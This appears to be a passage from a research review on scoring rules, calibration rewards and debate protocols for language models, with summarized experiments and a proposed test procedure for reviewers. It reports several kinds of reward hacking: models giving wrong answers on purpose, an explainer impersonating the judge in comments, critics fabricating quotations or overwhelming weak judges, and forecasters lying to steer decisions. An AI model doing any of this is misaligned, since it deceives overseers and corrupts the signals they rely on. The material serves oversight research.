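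The theorems assume that every agent knows the true probabilities. If one agent knows more than another, it may steer the team toward an option its rival misjudges. Suppose A has a 0.5 chance of working and B a 0.45 chance, but the second explainer believes that B's chance is 0.2. If the first explainer knows this, it can report 0.51 for B so that the team applies B. Its own expected error is (0.51 − 0.45)² = 0.004 and its rival's is (0.2 − 0.45)² = 0.063, so it gains 0.059 by lying. Two copies of one model with the same evidence avoid this problem, but they may collude more easily. The theorems also don't cover agents that can act on the world after forecasting, since these agents could make their own forecasts come true.

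### A toy experiment with competing predictors

Hudson tested the idea in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually chose the action that looked best according to the forecasts. The training signal included the effect of each forecast on that choice, so a model could learn to manipulate the decision maker.

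One model was trained on its own log score. Two others were trained on zero-sum scores, one against an identical frozen copy and the other against a second forecast from the same model. Parts of the network were randomly switched off to make those two forecasts differ. The first model became the most accurate about the actions taken, because it steered the decision maker toward predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose, then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With either zero-sum score, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results kept rising.

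In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two differing forecasts removed this behavior faster and more completely than training in which the forecast could not affect the choice. Competition against an identical copy did about as well as that training, as expected, since the two produce almost the same updates.

The results held when Hudson used the Brier score or averaged the forecasts. They show that zero-sum scoring removes an incentive the experimenter deliberately put into the training signal. A language model that advises people would get no such direct training signal about their choices, and its rival might have different information.

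### Choosing an answer as well as a confidence

Now suppose the team asks which line of a program causes a crash, and the explainer names a line and states its confidence. Its best guess has a 0.7 chance of being right. If it is rewarded by the Brier score alone, its expected score for naming that line with a confidence of 0.7 is 0.79. If it instead names a blank line, which can't be the cause, with a confidence of 0, it gets a perfect score of 1.

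The obvious fix is to add a point for a correct answer. The reward is then y − (y − r)², omitting the constant 1 in the Brier score, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r is the stated confidence. This is the same payment that gives an adviser a stake in success. An explainer that honestly reports its probability p of being right expects a reward of p², so it does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. Under the log score, the expected reward is instead p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which does not always rise with p.

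| Chance that the answer is right | Brier only | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

In the log version, an explainer whose best answer has less than about a 0.65 chance of being right does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer. Doubling the Brier penalty creates the same incentive when that chance is below 0.5.

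*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves the general condition. The bonus for correctness must be at least as large as the maximum amount by which the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong answer at the same stated confidence r. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2r, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score, the difference grows without limit as r approaches 0, so no bonus is large enough unless the designer also restricts the confidence values.

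*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) interprets the Brier version as an average over confidence thresholds. At a threshold t, the explainer answers only if its confidence is at least t, and earns 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. Averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives exactly the correctness-plus-Brier reward. The reward therefore suits a team that doesn't yet know how confident the explainer must be before the team acts on its answer.

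However, the reward gives little reason to attempt hard questions. If extra work raises the chance of a right answer from 0.05 to 0.10, the expected reward rises by 0.0075, compared with 0.05 for a plain correctness reward. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) identifies a related weakness: right and wrong answers earn the same reward when given with no confidence. It tries a Brier penalty one third as large, which would raise the gain in this example to 0.036.

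The team also has to set the question. If the explainer can choose which claim to make about the code, the reward of p² favors the claim most likely to be true, which may be that the file contains a function, over anything useful.

### Training with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues trained the small language model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had to guess. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

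| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar questions | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Similar questions | Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Six other sets of questions | Correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Six other sets of questions | Correctness + Brier | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In a separate run on mathematics problems, the combined reward cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy barely changed (72.7% against 72.9%). An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers.

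Training on the Brier score alone, without the correctness bonus, reduced accuracy to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, as the theory predicts. Scoring only the text where the model assessed its answer, and leaving the answer itself out of the update, prevented this.

They also tested the log version on a task where the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to guess the next, but could also give an invalid answer. The Brier version reached 34.4% accuracy, while the log version learned to give the invalid answer almost every time and scored 0%. The log version did not do this on the factual questions, where it reached 59.5% accuracy, so a reward that favors deliberate errors doesn't always produce them.

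Tan and colleagues found clearer evidence of deliberate errors with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a similar set of questions. These are its accuracy rates.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

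The two faulty rewards did the most relative damage on hard questions, where giving up raised the model's reward the most. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy under both faulty rewards fell to almost zero, but on an easier set, accuracy hardly changed under the doubled Brier penalty. A log penalty scaled down to about a fifth of its size caused no such damage. In theory, that version is safe as long as the designer keeps stated confidence between 1/203 and 202/203.

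A sound reward doesn't guarantee good results either. The hybrid rule that penalizes overconfidence heavily never favors a wrong answer, but on the harder mathematics set it reduced accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%, perhaps partly because it rewards uncertain answers so little. An honest answer with a 0.3 chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, compared with 0.09 under the Brier version.

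The reward may also fail to change stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several lightly tuned attempts to train Qwen3-14B with a correctness-plus-Brier reward. Over the 437 steps of the longest attempt, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a possible cause, that this kind of training learns only from confidence values the model already produces. A model that almost never says 0.6 has few chances to learn when 0.6 would be right. A team can check for this before training by sampling many answers and looking at the range of confidence values.

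## Whether trained models follow the incentives

A theorem about best responses describes an agent that has found its highest-scoring strategy. Training moves a model in small steps toward whatever scored higher among its sampled answers. The model may never reach the best strategy, or it may find a high-scoring one that the theorem's assumptions ruled out. Models do sometimes follow a score closely. For example, one model trained with the log penalty on confidence learned to give wrong answers on purpose. There is less evidence about protocols with several agents, and some of it, such as the prompted market-making experiment, involves no rewards.

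### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate starts with the claim that a particular answer is right. The prover splits this claim into subclaims, and the estimator assesses them. A larger model (GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash) then stands in for the judge, checking the last subclaim several times and taking the majority verdict.

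The prover and the estimator both began as copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, and in each round the estimator learned to minimize its Brier loss. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers, and penalized it for drifting far from the original model. The prover was updated only once every five rounds, so about 20 times at most.

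Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved very much like the model it started from. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

Guan and Hou call these failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity", meaning that honesty can be an equilibrium even when gradient-based training has no way to reach it. That may well be true of some protocols, but this experiment can't show it. If the incentives had misdirected training, the prover should have learned something other than honesty, but it learned almost nothing. This is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that agents converged on strategies that exploit the estimator.

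The estimator's failure is more informative because Guan and Hou replaced the protocol's bets with an ordinary Brier score on labeled subclaims, which made honesty the estimator's dominant strategy. When a model can't learn under those conditions, the cause is more likely to be the model or the labels than the game.

In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the second had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout, even though it had access to the passage. The verdict on the last subclaim also determined the labels for the claims above it, so when the chain of reasoning broke, those labels were close to arbitrary. The protocol's guarantee assumes that the prover fully understands a stable argument on nearly every question, but these provers did not. Guan and Hou list small models,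 shallow debates and weak supervision of the subclaims among their limitations.

The untrained baseline is also flawed, as they acknowledge, because when the estimator failed to produce a valid probability, its loss counted as zero, the same as for a perfect forecast. If a fifth of its outputs were invalid and the rest had an average loss of 0.30, the recorded average would be 0.24. If the estimator then learned to give only valid answers, with an average loss of 0.25, it would appear to have got worse. The accuracy of 0.6 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many subclaims were true, because if 60% were, an estimator could match it by always saying "true".

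The study therefore shows how hard the protocol is to run with small models and noisy labels, but not what would happen with models that can write coherent subclaims.

### Debate training with stronger models

Stronger models learn from debate rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played both an explainer, which wrote solutions, and a critic, which argued that they were wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times without knowing the right answer. The explainer's reward was the share of those judgments in its favor, r, and the critic's was 1 − r.

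| Source of the explainer's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

What happened after accuracy peaked matters more than the two-point gain. Without a critic, the explainer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before.

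Rewards also overrode instructions. When prompted to confirm correct solutions, the critic often did so early in training but rarely did later, since conceding earned no reward. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the explainer to give wrong answers, but training on the judge's verdicts brought its accuracy back to roughly the usual peak.

The critic followed its reward just as closely when that led away from the truth. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic fabricated quotations from the solution. They think debate training probably teaches players to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them.

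Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, found the same thing in a smaller experiment, with a Qwen3 model of 30 billion parameters and a much weaker Llama judge. The explainer's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, though they ran each setup only once. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, it agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in its last turn, when the explainer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers.

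These critics followed their incentive. A reward of 1 − r favors rejection whether or not the solution is wrong. If the critic instead had to state the probability that the solution is right, and was rewarded with a Brier score against the true answer, then a critic that considered a solution 95% likely to be right would average 0.14 for reporting 0.05 and 0.95 for reporting its true belief.

That kind of score needs known answers, and Kenton and colleagues tried two ways of using them. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change. Schemes that reward an explainer for improving a supervisor's forecast could have the same problem, since an incentive that is sound in theory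 may still give a weak training signal.

Whether the critic needs training is unsettled. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026) imitates training by sampling many answers and favoring those that score best. On programming problems, selecting solutions the judge rated highly raised the explainer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy, but optimizing that critic made no clear difference. Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because sampling optimizes the explainer far less than a long training run, which gives it time to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses. Arcadia's experiment also covered only 28 questions.

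A critic's value also depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, compared judges who heard only the explainer with judges who also heard a critic, without training any models. Debate helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and judges checked less once a critic had spoken.

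Human judges may benefit more from debate than model judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. It started low because the design included many people with mistaken beliefs. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

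### Measuring how much truth pays

Judge accuracy is the usual measure of a debate protocol, but it can be high even when the protocol has no safeguards against lying. If current models mostly tell the truth, a judge who believes everything an agent says will mostly be right, even though the agent would have been rewarded just as much for lying. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) therefore directly measures the agent's incentive to tell the truth.

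They run the protocol twice on each question, once with the agent defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the agent defended. The agent score difference is

ln(probability when defending the truth) − ln(probability when defending the falsehood).

If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29 in favor of the truth. The difference is zero for the judge who believes everything.

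The experiment used a Brier version of the measure, which runs from −2 to 2. The two figures in a range come from varying the number of turns and who speaks first.

| Protocol | What the judge has to go on | Agent score difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Arguments from both sides | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | No arguments | 1.24 |
| Propaganda | One argument from one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | A conversation with one side | 0.28 to 0.37 |

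Debate performed best, but only by a small margin. When both sides speak at once, a difference of 1.42 means that the judge assigns the right answer an average probability of about 0.86, compared with about 0.81 when judging alone. Consultancy did much more harm, because talking to a single persuasive agent made the judge much easier to mislead.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues present this as a demonstration. It covers 100 grade-school mathematics problems with one judge, GPT-4o mini, and five agents, two of which had a calculator. The agents lied because a prompt told them to, and a model that had learned to lie for reward might lie better. An average can also hide questions on which lying scores higher. If telling the truth scores 1 point more than lying on 90 questions and 1 point less on the other 10, its average advantage is 0.8 points, but an agent that can tell the questions apart will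 lie on those 10. The researchers suggest looking at the worst cases as well.

### What models say about their own chances

An honest report is inaccurate if the belief behind it is inaccurate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions in three rounds. After each speech, both sides privately stated their probability of winning.

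| Debaters | After the opening speech | After the closing speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Copies that can see each other's figures | 63.5% | 74.2% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident of winning. Each side stated its confidence before reading the other's latest speech, so both could have had honest reasons for optimism in a particular debate, and the paper goes too far in calling this logically impossible. But exactly one side wins each debate, so calibrated confidence must average 50% over both sides. On a Brier score where higher is better, a debater that always said 83% and won half the time would average 0.64, while one that always said 50% would average 0.75.

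However, the models received no such score, and the prompt may have encouraged exaggeration by presenting the figures as bets in dollar amounts. In an even-money bet, anyone who thinks they will probably win maximizes their average winnings by staking everything, just as the linear scoring rule rewards a report of certainty. A different prompt, with an instruction to consider why the opponent might win, reduced the rise in confidence to about 3 points. Prasad and Nguyen could not compare confidence with actual results, because their AI juries gave inconsistent verdicts.

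Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy when models discuss a question to reach a shared answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested groups of ten copies of a small model on hard mathematics and science questions. In the worst case, the copies reported an average confidence of 98.1% and were right 14.4% of the time. In all six combinations of model and question set, the gap in confidence between right and wrong copies was smaller after discussion than after each copy revised its answer alone.

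The pattern was similar in thousands of group discussions that Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Confidence rose by 10.5 points in discussions that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 in those that ended with a right one. Final confidence averaged 89.3% for wrong answers and 93.1% for right ones, which implies that the gap shrank from about 9 points to 4. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), by contrast, confidence predicted correctness slightly better in the second round than in the first, but still barely better than chance. It had a correlation of 0.69 with the agent's own earlier confidence and only 0.10 with being right.

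None of these studies rewarded models for accurate confidence. Training with a Brier reward has greatly improved calibration on single questions, so the studies' figures are a baseline, not a limit on what scoring can achieve.

### A test procedure

Before testing the incentives, a reviewer should check that the labels give the model something to learn from. Guan and Hou suggest a sensible order for future work: make the labels reliable, train the estimator alone, train the prover against a frozen estimator, and then train both together. Honest forecasts of an unreliable label bunch toward the middle of the probability range, so bunching is a sign of bad labels. The reviewer should count invalid outputs separately and never as perfect scores.

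The first test compares the confidence an explainer reports under the protocol with the reviewer's estimate of its belief when nothing depends on the answer. To estimate that belief, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend sampling the model many times or reading the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. These probabilities are harder to interpret in long texts than for a single "yes" or "no". *The Confident Liar* (2026) tracks them through whole debate speeches and finds that they swing sharply near the end. Written private reasoning is a weaker check. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates between copies, when that reasoning contained a confidence figure, it disagreed with the stated one 18% of the time, and 20% of the time when the opponent could see the stated figure.

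Comparing both numbers with the truth separates two problems that look alike from outside.

| Private confidence | Stated confidence | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated | Higher than private | The explainer gains from overstating, for example through approval or a prize |
| Calibrated | Clustered just above a threshold | A bonus for clearing that threshold |
| Too high | About the same as private | An honest report of a bad belief, which needs better training or evidence |
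| Varies with accuracy | Nearly always 100% | The explainer has not learned to put its uncertainty into numbers |

For the second test, the reviewer trains a copy of the explainer to get the highest reward it can by any means the real protocol would allow. The reviewer then compares this copy with an honest version, which can be the original model with its reports replaced by its private probabilities. Both answer the same questions, and the reviewer calculates how much more reward the trained copy gets under the protocol and how much better or worse its Brier score is against known answers. If the copy gets 0.07 more reward but its Brier score is worse by 0.09, it has found a way to gain reward through dishonesty. If the difference in reward varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 150 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.07, and about 800 give the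 same chance of detecting a gain of 0.03.

Arcadia Alignment's sampling method offers a cheaper first attempt. The reviewer collects N answers and ranks them by reward, with rank N the best. Drawing n of them with replacement and keeping the best draw selects the answer of rank k with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 answers and n = 10, the top answer's chance of being selected rises from 2% to 18%. The reviewer can raise n and check whether accuracy rises or falls as reward increases. A fall is clear evidence of a flaw, but a rise is weaker evidence of safety, because sampling can't reveal a trick the model never tries, whereas training can gradually build one up. The reviewer should therefore follow up with real training and test several checkpoints.

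The third test mixes in held-out questions with known answers so that neither the agents nor the judge can recognize them. These questions should resemble the ones the team can't check as closely as possible, since success in mathematics may not carry over to judgments about, say, maintainable design. The reviewer tracks the judge's two kinds of error separately on these questions and, following Elasky and colleagues, checks whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone.

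| Result on held-out questions | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| Neither reward nor accuracy changes | Training has failed, so the test says nothing about the incentive |
| Reward rises, accuracy falls and the judge accepts more wrong answers | The explainer is exploiting the judge |
| The judge rejects more right answers | The critic is exploiting the judge |
| Results are good on training questions but poor on held-out ones | The model has learned features of the training set |
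| The critic is no better than the judge | Adding the critic is unlikely to help, even if it is honest |

The result in the third row can appear while the explainer is still improving, as it did for Wells and colleagues. A reviewer who looked only at the explainer's accuracy would then pass a protocol whose verdicts were becoming useless. Changing the judge or raising the word limit can also invalidate an earlier pass, so the team should repeat the second and third tests after either change.
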